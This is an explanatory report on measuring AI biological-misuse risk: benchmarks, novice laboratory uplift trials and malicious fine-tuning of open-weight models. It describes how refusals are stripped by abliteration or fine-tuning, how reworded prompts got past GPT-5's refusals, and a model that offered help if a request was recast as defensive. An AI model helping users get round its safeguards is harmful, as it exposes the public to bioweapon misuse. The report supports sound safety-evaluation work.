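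Only five models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and all five had risk rates of 1.1 percent or less. GPT-5 refused 97.5 percent of the original prompts, but when the testers reworded 50 of them, about half produced a predicted risk. Quan and colleagues also trained a separate filter that blocked 98.9 percent of the prompts, but someone with an open-weight model could leave out the filter and remove the model's refusals.

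SPIKE-Bench uses a program to predict whether proteins are toxic. Quan and colleagues did not make or test the proteins in a laboratory, to avoid creating verified harmful sequences. The program recognized 93 percent of known toxins and wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of ordinary proteins, but it also labeled 57 percent of random strings with the same mix of amino acids as real toxins as toxic. The plausibility checks removed all of these false alarms, so the results depend heavily on those checks. A stricter folding requirement lowered the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 43.3 to 16.6 percent, but it would also have excluded a third of real toxins. The ranking of the models changed much less than their rates.

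It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain. The prompts describe toxins whose sequences are already in a public database, and about a fifth of the plausible answers were near-copies of an entry there. An attacker would still have to turn a sequence into a protein that folds and works, and then get it to a victim. SPIKE-Bench therefore provides a strong argument against using refusal rates to measure safety, but only weak evidence that these models can design working toxins.

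### How scores go wrong

A benchmark score can be too high because the model was trained on the questions. Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained their adversarial version of gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and on several other public benchmarks, which then could not serve as tests of that version. Other developers may train on test questions by accident when they collect text from the web, and outsiders cannot check without the training data. A model with a search tool can also look up the answer during the test, so Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that carried the ProtocolQA protocols.

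Private questions are the best remedy, and RAND has not published the questions from its test of how well models choose software. Testers can run an open-weight model themselves and keep the questions from its developer, whereas a test of a closed model normally passes through the provider's servers.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on a text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold over that period. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score too high for it to distinguish them. Well before a benchmark is saturated, it stops being useful as evidence that a model lacks a skill. A score of 61 percent on the virology test still leaves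 room to rank models, but nobody could use it to argue that a model is bad at troubleshooting.

The marking may also be wrong. Testers use language models to mark written answers because expert time is expensive, but how well the models mark depends on the question. Quan and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand to see how well automated methods recognize refusals. The language model they chose agreed with the human consensus 90 percent of the time, about as often as the two human markers agreed with each other. A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" missed 41 of 94 refusals.

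Language models were much worse at technical judgments. The team asked five of them which of one model's answers were genuine biological threats, and compared their verdicts with the 320 answers that SPIKE-Bench's software had flagged. The best identified 56 of these, and each of the others identified four or fewer. The software's verdicts are also predictions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the language models were wrong. It is still a good reason to have experts mark a sample by hand and to publish how often the machine marker agrees with them. A fixed rule is safer for tasks with a definite answer. Lee and colleagues used such rules for their main agent scores and machine markers only for supplementary detail.

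"Expert level" means something different in almost every benchmark, as the baselines for four of them show.

| Test | Source of the expert figure | Expert figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average of about three dozen virologists, each in their own specialties | 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Expert at the 80th percentile | 54% |
| OpenAI and Gryphon, tacit knowledge | The answer that most experts chose for each question | 80% |
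| OpenAI and Gryphon, long answers | Approximate expert baseline | 20% |

The most common answer in a group is usually better than a typical member's answer, so a model that scores 75 percent on the tacit knowledge test could fall below a baseline set by the experts' most common answers and still beat most of those experts. The choice of experts affects the baseline just as much. OpenAI's definition of an expert includes both a recent PhD with one year in the laboratory and a virologist with twenty, and a developer who recruited only highly experienced virologists would find it easier to report that its model falls short. With twelve experts, as in TroubleshootingBench, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and replacing one expert could change it.

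Testers sometimes also give people and models different questions. The virologists' average comes from the full test, which includes images. Wallace and colleagues used 101 text-only questions because gpt-oss cannot read images, so its score is not directly comparable with the virologists' average.

For open-weight models, the most serious mistake is to count refusals as wrong answers. The released gpt-oss scored about 0 percent on the long-answer test because it refused the questions, but it exceeded the expert baseline after OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and improved its biology. The released model refused fewer than 3 percent of the SPIKE-Bench prompts, so its refusal rate varied between tests.

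Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. In the RAND study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed most attempts at the antibody task because they refused or a filter stopped them. Lee and colleagues had expected these to be among the most capable models, and they reported the blocked attempts separately instead of presenting them as lack of skill. Another model, tried during development, refused a request and then offered to help if the user restated the goal as defensive. A useful report lists refusals, wrong answers and correct answers separately, then repeats the test on a version of the model that does not refuse.

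### Low scores and high scores

A low score can support the claim that a model cannot help with the real task if the test is easier than that task and measures a skill the attacker needs. For example, a model that cannot find one planted error in a complete written protocol is unlikely to diagnose a real failure from a novice's incomplete description. To use a low score this way, testers must have removed the model's refusals, given it suitable tools and checked that the answer key is correct, since errors in the key also lower scores.

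Whether the skill is indispensable depends on the attacker. If the model is useless at troubleshooting, a novice with no other source of help will get stuck, but a trained virologist may not need that help. A low troubleshooting score would therefore support a safety claim only about such novices.

A score below the expert baseline does not necessarily show that a model is safe. Suppose experts score 50 percent on a test, novices working alone score 5 percent, and the model scores 35 percent. A developer could truthfully report that the model falls well short of experts, even though it scores seven times as high as the novices it might help. A comparison with novices working without the model is more relevant to claims about novices, so developers would need to measure that baseline as well.

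A high score removes one reason for believing that a model is safe, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous, because a user would also have to complete the other necessary steps and recognize when the model was wrong. Hindustan Times reports that novices in a randomized laboratory trial got no significant benefit from AI models. A developer whose model outperforms virologists at troubleshooting can no longer cite that test as evidence that the model can't help with misuse, and needs to find out what people can do with the model in a laboratory.

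## Measuring whether a model helps people in the laboratory

The direct way to find out what people can do with a model is to give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Researchers usually call this an uplift study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift study" as a main term because the term doesn't specify a study's design or what the study measures. Two uplift studies can therefore report very different results without contradicting each other, as happened in 2026.

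### How a controlled study works

The strongest design is the randomized controlled trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the adversary in the safety claim and assign them to groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the more skilled ones might choose the model, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of skill from the effect of the model. Both groups usually have internet access and only one has the model, so the difference between their results measures what the model adds to ordinary searching.

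Volunteers cannot ethically make a pathogen, so they do harmless stand-in tasks that require similar skills. Researchers record the main outcome and the criterion for success before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick whichever comparison looked best. The people who judge the work should not know which group produced it.

The largest public trial of this kind cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a co-author's post for METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities. That is not much for a company that trains frontier models. LAB-Bench, the collection of biology tests, cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test about $0.4 million, according to the same post. Testers can quickly rerun a benchmark on a new model, but a trial takes months. The co-author considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

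Early studies asked people to write plans rather than do laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarizes the two best-known studies. In RAND's exercise of January 2024, teams with a language model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams without one. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither result shows whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

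### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices did physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to have access to AI models as well.

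Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The AI group could use, without safety classifiers, any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. The organizers blocked AI tools for this group and blocked email and messaging for everyone.

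The participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. For safety, the virus they produced was harmless and could not replicate by itself. The tasks also used unrelated biological materials, so that nobody carried out the whole process on a single virus.

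The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group managed this. The rates for the separate tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
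| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the analysis of all 153 people. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 63 percent of the control group, which was a significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence, because leaving out the dropouts partly undoes the randomization and Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for their number.

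The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The 22 comparisons are far from independent, because a person who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. It still suggests that the models helped people get started.

Usage records help explain the modest results. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. About 40 percent never uploaded a photograph of their work, although this count excludes Claude, whose logs did not include files. In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no better at requesting the right ones because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube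 as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison depends heavily on one or two results. One more success would have raised the AI group's rate to 6.5 percent, almost the same as the internet group's 6.6 percent, and two more would have raised it to 7.8 percent.

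A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of effects that are compatible with the data. For a rough 95 percent interval, take the observed difference, which is −1.4 percentage points, and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The interval therefore runs from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got a slightly wider range, from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. Doubling the internet group's success rate would add 6.6 points, which is just outside the rough interval and just inside the more careful one. The trial therefore cannot exclude a near doubling of novices' success, or even a full one. It cannot exclude a halving either.

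The trial was too small because its designers expected far more people to succeed. A study's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12 and 27 percent. The trial had only about 36 percent power, at the internet group's success rate, to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is nearly a doubling of the success rate.

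A trial with 80 percent power to detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, using the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level, would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 320

people in each group. That is 640 in all, more than four times as many as took part. (A one-sided test, which Hong and colleagues used, looks only for an improvement and would need about 250 per group.) If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, the larger trial would cost about $8 million, though the METR post says most of the costs are fixed. Researchers could instead choose tasks that about half the participants complete, for which a smaller trial can detect a doubling. Growing cells was such a task, and it gave the clearest result. But success at one easier task is a poorer guide to whether somebody could complete the whole sequence.

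Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get more information from the same participants. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any improvement at about 86 percent. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding. Even a modest gain could matter if it applied to every step. If three independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. The steps in the trial were not independent, however, since participants had to grow cells before they could produce the virus. The statistical model's estimate for the core sequence was also only 1.32, with an interval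 from 0.69 to 2.35.

### Evidence that uplift is small

A study that reports "no significant difference" did not detect an effect, but the effect could still be large. A trial with five people in each group would almost always report no significant difference, whatever the model could do, so a developer who wanted a reassuring result could get one by recruiting fewer people.

To show that uplift is low, a developer has to set a limit in advance and show that the entire confidence interval lies below it. The trial by Hong and colleagues set no such limit because it was meant to detect an improvement. Its confidence intervals for the core sequence still show which claims of low uplift it could have supported.

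| Claim about AI's effect on novices | Upper end of the 95% interval | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds less than 5 percentage points | 6.9 points | No |
| Adds less than 10 percentage points | 6.9 points | Yes |
| Less than doubles success | 2.62 times | No |
| Less than triples success | 2.62 times | Yes |

The trial is thus fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase what novices could do in eight weeks, but poor evidence against a moderate effect. The METR post reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the trial.

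Stricter limits require much larger trials. Suppose a model makes no difference, and 6.6 percent of each group succeed. A trial would need about 390 people per group for an 80 percent chance that the whole interval falls below 5 points, and about 2,400 per group for a limit of 2 points. A developer is unlikely to run a laboratory trial with nearly 5,000 novices, so a claim of very low uplift will have to rest partly on other evidence.

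Statistics cannot determine where the limit should be, because that depends on how much danger a given uplift adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 results exclude a fivefold uplift on the core sequence. However, the link from uplift to outbreaks is only a judgment, and forecasters had overestimated how well novices would do in this trial.

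### Why novices did better on written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, seems at first to contradict the laboratory trial. The researchers gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did long computing tasks, and each person worked either with AI or without it.

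The reported result that people with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with AI, above the expert average of 22.2 percent. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

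The study has its own weaknesses, since only ten people answered all the written questions between them, and usually only two attempted each one. But neither different models nor small numbers explain the disagreement. Both studies used o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an improvement of three and a half times is above the top of the laboratory trial's interval for the core sequence.

The more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. On a written test, a participant can hand in the model's answer, but in a laboratory someone has to carry out the procedure with steady hands and keep the sample clean. On a test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 49.2 percent, whereas novices using them scored 25.3 percent, so the novices' involvement seems to have lowered the score on that test.

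The laboratory novices also had to work out what to ask, and mistakes had more serious consequences for them. A score of 27.7 percent on the virology test is higher than the experts' score, but nearly three in four answers were still wrong, and participants with AI were poor at telling which. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time.

The advantage of AI disappeared on one of the computing tasks, where the group with it scored 53 percent and the group without it scored 58. Both groups had received the scientific paper on which the task was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this reduced a literature search to reading one paper. This remains a plausible guess, because only 15 people did the task and the instructions accidentally left out a section. Across the whole study, they think that correcting major errors may account for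 more of the benefit than explanations or information gathering.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge, because no participant did laboratory work, and they call the effect in a physical laboratory an open question. They also report that 89.6 percent of AI users gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They inferred this largely from what participants wrote about their work, so the figure may include people who had difficulty but did not mention it.

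Which study matters more depends on the adversary in the safety claim. For a novice who has never worked in a laboratory, the trial by Hong and colleagues is the better guide. A trained technician without specialist knowledge already has the manual skills the novices lacked, so the written results may be closer to what that person would gain. Companies have already acted on results of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

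### What the studies leave out for open models

Participants in both studies used general-purpose models, mostly from companies that keep their weights closed. A hostile user of an open-weight model might have a version that an expert has altered to stop refusing and trained further in biology, but neither study gave participants such a version. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

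A trial for an open release would need three groups. One would have only the internet, another would also have the best existing open model, and the third would have a tampered version of the new model. Comparing the third group with the first would measure absolute uplift, and comparing it with the second would measure what the release adds. Evaluators would have to tamper with the existing model just as thoroughly, because otherwise the second comparison would partly reflect the difference in tampering. The second difference would probably be smaller than the first, so the trial would need more people than one designed to measure absolute uplift. The evaluators would also have to keep the tampered models on isolated machines, because a leaked copy could cause the harm they were studying.

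The models are also out of date. The newest ones given to the laboratory participants were GPT-5, added in the trial's seventh week, and Claude Opus 4.1, added a few days before the end. Judging by CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, the best open models of 2026 are probably more capable overall than any model the novices used, so the trial cannot show that the 2026 models are harmless. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models improve, but the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on the 2025 trial when it discusses novices in the laboratory.

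People also need time to learn how to use a model well. Four hours of general training may not be enough, and an adversary who spends a year with the same model could get far more out of it. Other developers may also build tools that make up for a user's lack of skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software built around a model can improve the model's performance. Hong and colleagues mention systems designed for biology that make fewer errors when analyzing sequences, one of the weak points in their trial.

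The laboratory trial also left out experienced scientists. They can recognize bad advice and ask better questions, so a model might help them more than it helps novices, or it might help them less because they already know most of what it can tell them. According to the METR post, trials with teams of experts will probably be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work may be dangerous. The participants also didn't have to find materials, equip a laboratory or connect the separate tasks into one project. A real attempt could last much longer than eight weeks, which would give people more time to recover from bad advice but also more opportunities to fail at something a model cannot help with.

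Timing is the hardest problem to fix. Companies launched four frontier models during the trial, and they often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. The METR post therefore proposes trials every six months, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. It says this works only if release decisions are at least partly reversible, so that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a risk. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so a developer of an open model needs the trial results before release. It could shorten the wait by testing a tampered version of its previous model in the laboratory and using benchmarks to estimate how much more the new one can do. But the large gap between scores on written tests and laboratory results in 2025 makes such an estimate unreliable.

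## Testing the model after an adversary has modified it

Evaluators should run both laboratory trials and benchmarks for an open release on a tampered version of the model. They should use the most capable version that an adversary could make within the budget named in the safety claim, rather than a typical one, because one skilled person can share a better version with others. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), assessing the worst-case risk of an open-weight model requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Few developers have published evidence that they do this. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026) and found that only one met their four proposed criteria for testing such models.

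### Removing refusals

An adversary can make a model more willing to help, which brings out what it already knows, or can add to its knowledge of the dangerous subject. Evaluators need to distinguish these changes because they take different amounts of resources.

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a large open model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing costs. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), journalists at the Financial Times did the same to a newer Meta model in under ten minutes, using a ready-made tool and no specialist hardware.

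Abliteration can remove almost all of a model's refusals. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a test by the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism that scores models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse a terrorist's requests. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after abliteration. The test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer, so the drop shows only that the model refuses less often.

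The RAND study that Guerra led concerns stronger models. She told RAND in an interview that obtaining a highly capable open-weight model and removing its refusals is "within reach of many capable actors". In the interview she does not name the models, give any scores, or say what the removal cost or whether her team also trained the models further in biology. Her finding is a good reason to expect refusals to fail, but a developer could not use it to estimate the cost of tampering with a particular model.

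Sources disagree somewhat about how well removing refusals works on the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls abliteration uncertain at frontier scale and warns that it often degrades the model. Guerra's finding is compatible with this if the result depends on skill, since a crude alteration may damage a model that a careful one would leave intact. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while keeping its performance on a general science test. If an evaluator's altered copy has become worse at ordinary tasks, the evaluator probably altered it badly, and the copy's low biology score is weak evidence about what a better engineer could achieve.

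### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a free software package from the research organization FAR.AI, measures how much danger a model's refusals conceal. It defines "effective dangerous capabilities" as a model's ability to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this ability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

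The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measure two things separately and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a proxy test such as WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant facts. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The toolkit has 283 such requests for biology. A language model wrote them, and another language model judges whether each reply complies.

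Suppose a released model answers 70 percent of the proxy questions correctly but complies with only 10 percent of the harmful requests. Its effective capability is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. After someone removes the refusals, it answers 69 percent correctly and complies with 98 percent, so its effective capability becomes 0.69 × 0.98 ≈ 0.68. The safety gap is the difference, 0.61. Effective capability has risen almost tenfold, even though accuracy has fallen slightly.

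Multiplying the two figures assumes that the model is as accurate on the requests it answers as on those it refuses, which may be false. If the released model is right on all of the few requests it answers, its true figure is 0.10 rather than 0.07, and if it is wrong on all of them, the figure is zero. The assumption hardly matters after tampering, because the model then answers nearly everything and the same reasoning gives a range of only 0.67 to 0.69. The formula is therefore most reliable for the tampered model, which is the one that matters.

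Guessing is a bigger problem because, on a test with four options, a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would score 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.25, which looks fairly dangerous. Testers can correct for this by counting only accuracy above chance. An accuracy of 0.69 then becomes (0.69 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.59, and the tampered model's effective capability falls from 0.68 to about 0.57. The corrected figure is still not the probability that a user gets a working plan, because it combines how often the model recognizes facts on one set of questions with how often it is willing to answer another set.

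A developer could also mistake a small gap for evidence of safety. If the model in the example had complied with 98 percent of harmful requests from the start, its gap would be about zero, but it would be just as dangerous. GLM-5.2 may be a real case. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, which leaves hardly any gap to measure on such tasks. A safety claim should therefore depend on the score after tampering, while the gap shows how misleading a test of the released model would have been.

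Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap for two families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, which range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models grew, probably because larger models have more knowledge for the same refusal training to conceal. If this pattern continues, tests of released versions will become more misleading as open models improve.

The toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server, but some leading open models are larger. It also leaves out the second kind of change, because it gets a model to comply with harmful requests but does not try to make it better at biology. The score after modification is therefore only a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve.

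### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI tried to make both changes before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the release's two models, and trained it to be as dangerous as they could. OpenAI's engineers acted as the adversary with the seven-figure computing budget and used the company's most effective internal methods.

The team mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. To remove the refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. To improve its biology, they trained it to solve biological problems while using a web browser, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing raised scores on tests of biological risk. They combined public and in-house biology questions with artificial exercises in finding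 faults in laboratory protocols, which they added because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at this skill.

The team then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse and with three open-weight models as released by their developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

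| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on threat creation | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Significantly better than the others |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

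(The 1.2-point deficit on the tacit knowledge test that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports may refer to another version of gpt-oss. A difference this small means little either way.)

Despite the exercises, the fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding faults in protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, and in August 2025 they wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release it. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

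The TroubleshootingBench results fit this conclusion least well. Of all the tests, it is the hardest to pass by memorizing public text, and gpt-oss clearly beat competing open-weight models on it both before and after fine-tuning. The test is small and covers only one skill, but a reader who trusted it more than the others would conclude that the release improved on the best troubleshooting available from open-weight models, even without fine-tuning.

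Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool, both well within reach of an adversary with much less than a million dollars. The specialized training seems to have added comparatively little. One possible explanation, which would support the safety claim, is that the model was already close to the best it could do because OpenAI had trained it extensively before release. The other, which would undermine the claim, is that the team did not find a good way to spend money on improving its biological ability. Testing a single line of attack cannot show which explanation is correct.

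Wallace and colleagues tried one other way to raise the scores. They had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times independently and took the most common answer. This did not help, which is mild evidence that the model was near its limit on those questions.

Their list of limitations gives more weight to the second explanation. The training sets were fairly small and left out many skills. The tools were simple, and in biology the model had a browser but no specialized software. RAND's Lee and colleagues have since found that agents can begin to operate such software, so a present-day adversary would probably supply it. The team also did no additional pretraining, for instance on the hazardous documents OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. They think this might have produced further gains, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.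 Any of these improvements might have raised the fine-tuned model's scores, so its results are a lower bound on the worst case, although the paper's title describes them as an estimate of it.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so their comparison overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. They partly made up for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as a rough guide to what an open model could do with a browser. They argue that most differences in the setup favored gpt-oss, so a rival that still did better was better. This argument is sound for the tests on which a rival matched or beat gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, where the rivals scored lower, nobody knows how much of the gap similar training would have closed.

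### What the finding is worth now

The study's conclusions depend on models that are no longer at the frontier. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 was presumably below the threshold too. But even in 2025, the distance between o3 and the threshold was uncertain. That July, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology.

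Open models have also advanced. The Next Web reports that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than o3, on biology and hacking tasks. Moonshot has followed Kimi K2 with Kimi K3, and CBS News reports that the company says K3 still trails the best closed models.

The finding that gpt-oss adds little harm beyond what is otherwise available is probably better supported now, because someone looking for the most capable open model for biology in 2026 would have little reason to choose one from August 2025.

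The model's absolute risk may have grown over the same period, even though its weights have not changed. An adversary can now combine them with better tools, and can train the model on answers from stronger open models that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. The 2025 scores may therefore understate what people can do with those weights today.

A developer releasing a new model can reuse the study's method but not its result. Showing that a tampered model stays below o3 would still be informative, but GLM-5.2 would probably exceed o3 in biology even without tampering. The developer could instead show that its model adds little to what the best open models can already do, but that comparison alone would miss any cumulative rise in capability since gpt-oss. Repeating the study in 2026 would require comparing the model with current open models that the evaluators had also fine-tuned, and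 with a fixed danger level that doesn't depend on what other models can do.

### Budgets and effort

Casper and colleagues observe that the field has no common tampering evaluation, and that this may encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that defeat only the attacks in their own tests. Readers can still judge whether evaluators tried hard enough for a low score to be convincing if the evaluators report the budgets they assumed, how the score changed with effort, which tools the model had, how many independent attempts they made and why they stopped.

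Testing at a single budget leaves out too much. The gpt-oss study gives the budget its adversary might have, but not results for attacks with smaller or larger budgets. Suppose experts set the danger level on a test at 50, and evaluators tamper with two models at four budgets.

| Tampering budget | Best score, model A | Best score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30 | 27 |
| $10,000 | 38 | 32 |
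| $100,000 | 41 | 37 |
| $1 million | 42 | 42 |

At $1 million, model A has almost stopped improving, but model B still gains 5 points each time the budget rises tenfold. An evaluation at $1 million alone would miss this difference and rate the models equally safe. Model B is 8 points below the danger level. If its trend continued, it would reach that level after 8/5 = 1.6 tenfold increases in budget, which is a factor of 10^1.6 ≈ 40, or a budget of about $40 million.

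This margin shrinks as better methods and tools make tampering cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given score fell tenfold each year, $1 million would be enough after about 19 months. A claim that model B was safe for two years against a million-dollar adversary would then be false, even though the model had passed its test by 8 points. (The numbers are invented, and real curves would be less regular.) Evaluators should state the budget in money rather than training steps. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

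Evaluators can also apply a stopping rule to the same table. They should set the rule before they begin, because otherwise a developer could stop as soon as the results looked acceptable. They might agree to stop only when two successive tenfold increases have each added less than 2 points, or when the money runs out. Model A has not yet met the first condition, because its last two increases added 3 points and then 1. If the money runs out first, evaluators should conclude that the score was still rising, or had only begun to level off, when testing ended.

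Evaluators also have to make several independent attempts, because success depends on choices that no single team will always make well. Suppose five competent teams try to push a model past the danger level and all fail. If p is the probability that another team of similar skill would succeed, the chance of five failures is (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.45. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, five failures are therefore compatible with nearly half of all such teams succeeding. The risk also grows with the number of adversaries. If each of 20 groups has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a successful method, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent, and if that group publishes its method, others can use it.

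No developer will hire hundreds of teams, so the attempts should differ as much as possible. Five teams that use the same training method and data provide little more evidence than one. It would be better to have an internal team, which knows the model best, and outside teams with their own methods and a reason to succeed, such as a bonus for the highest score.

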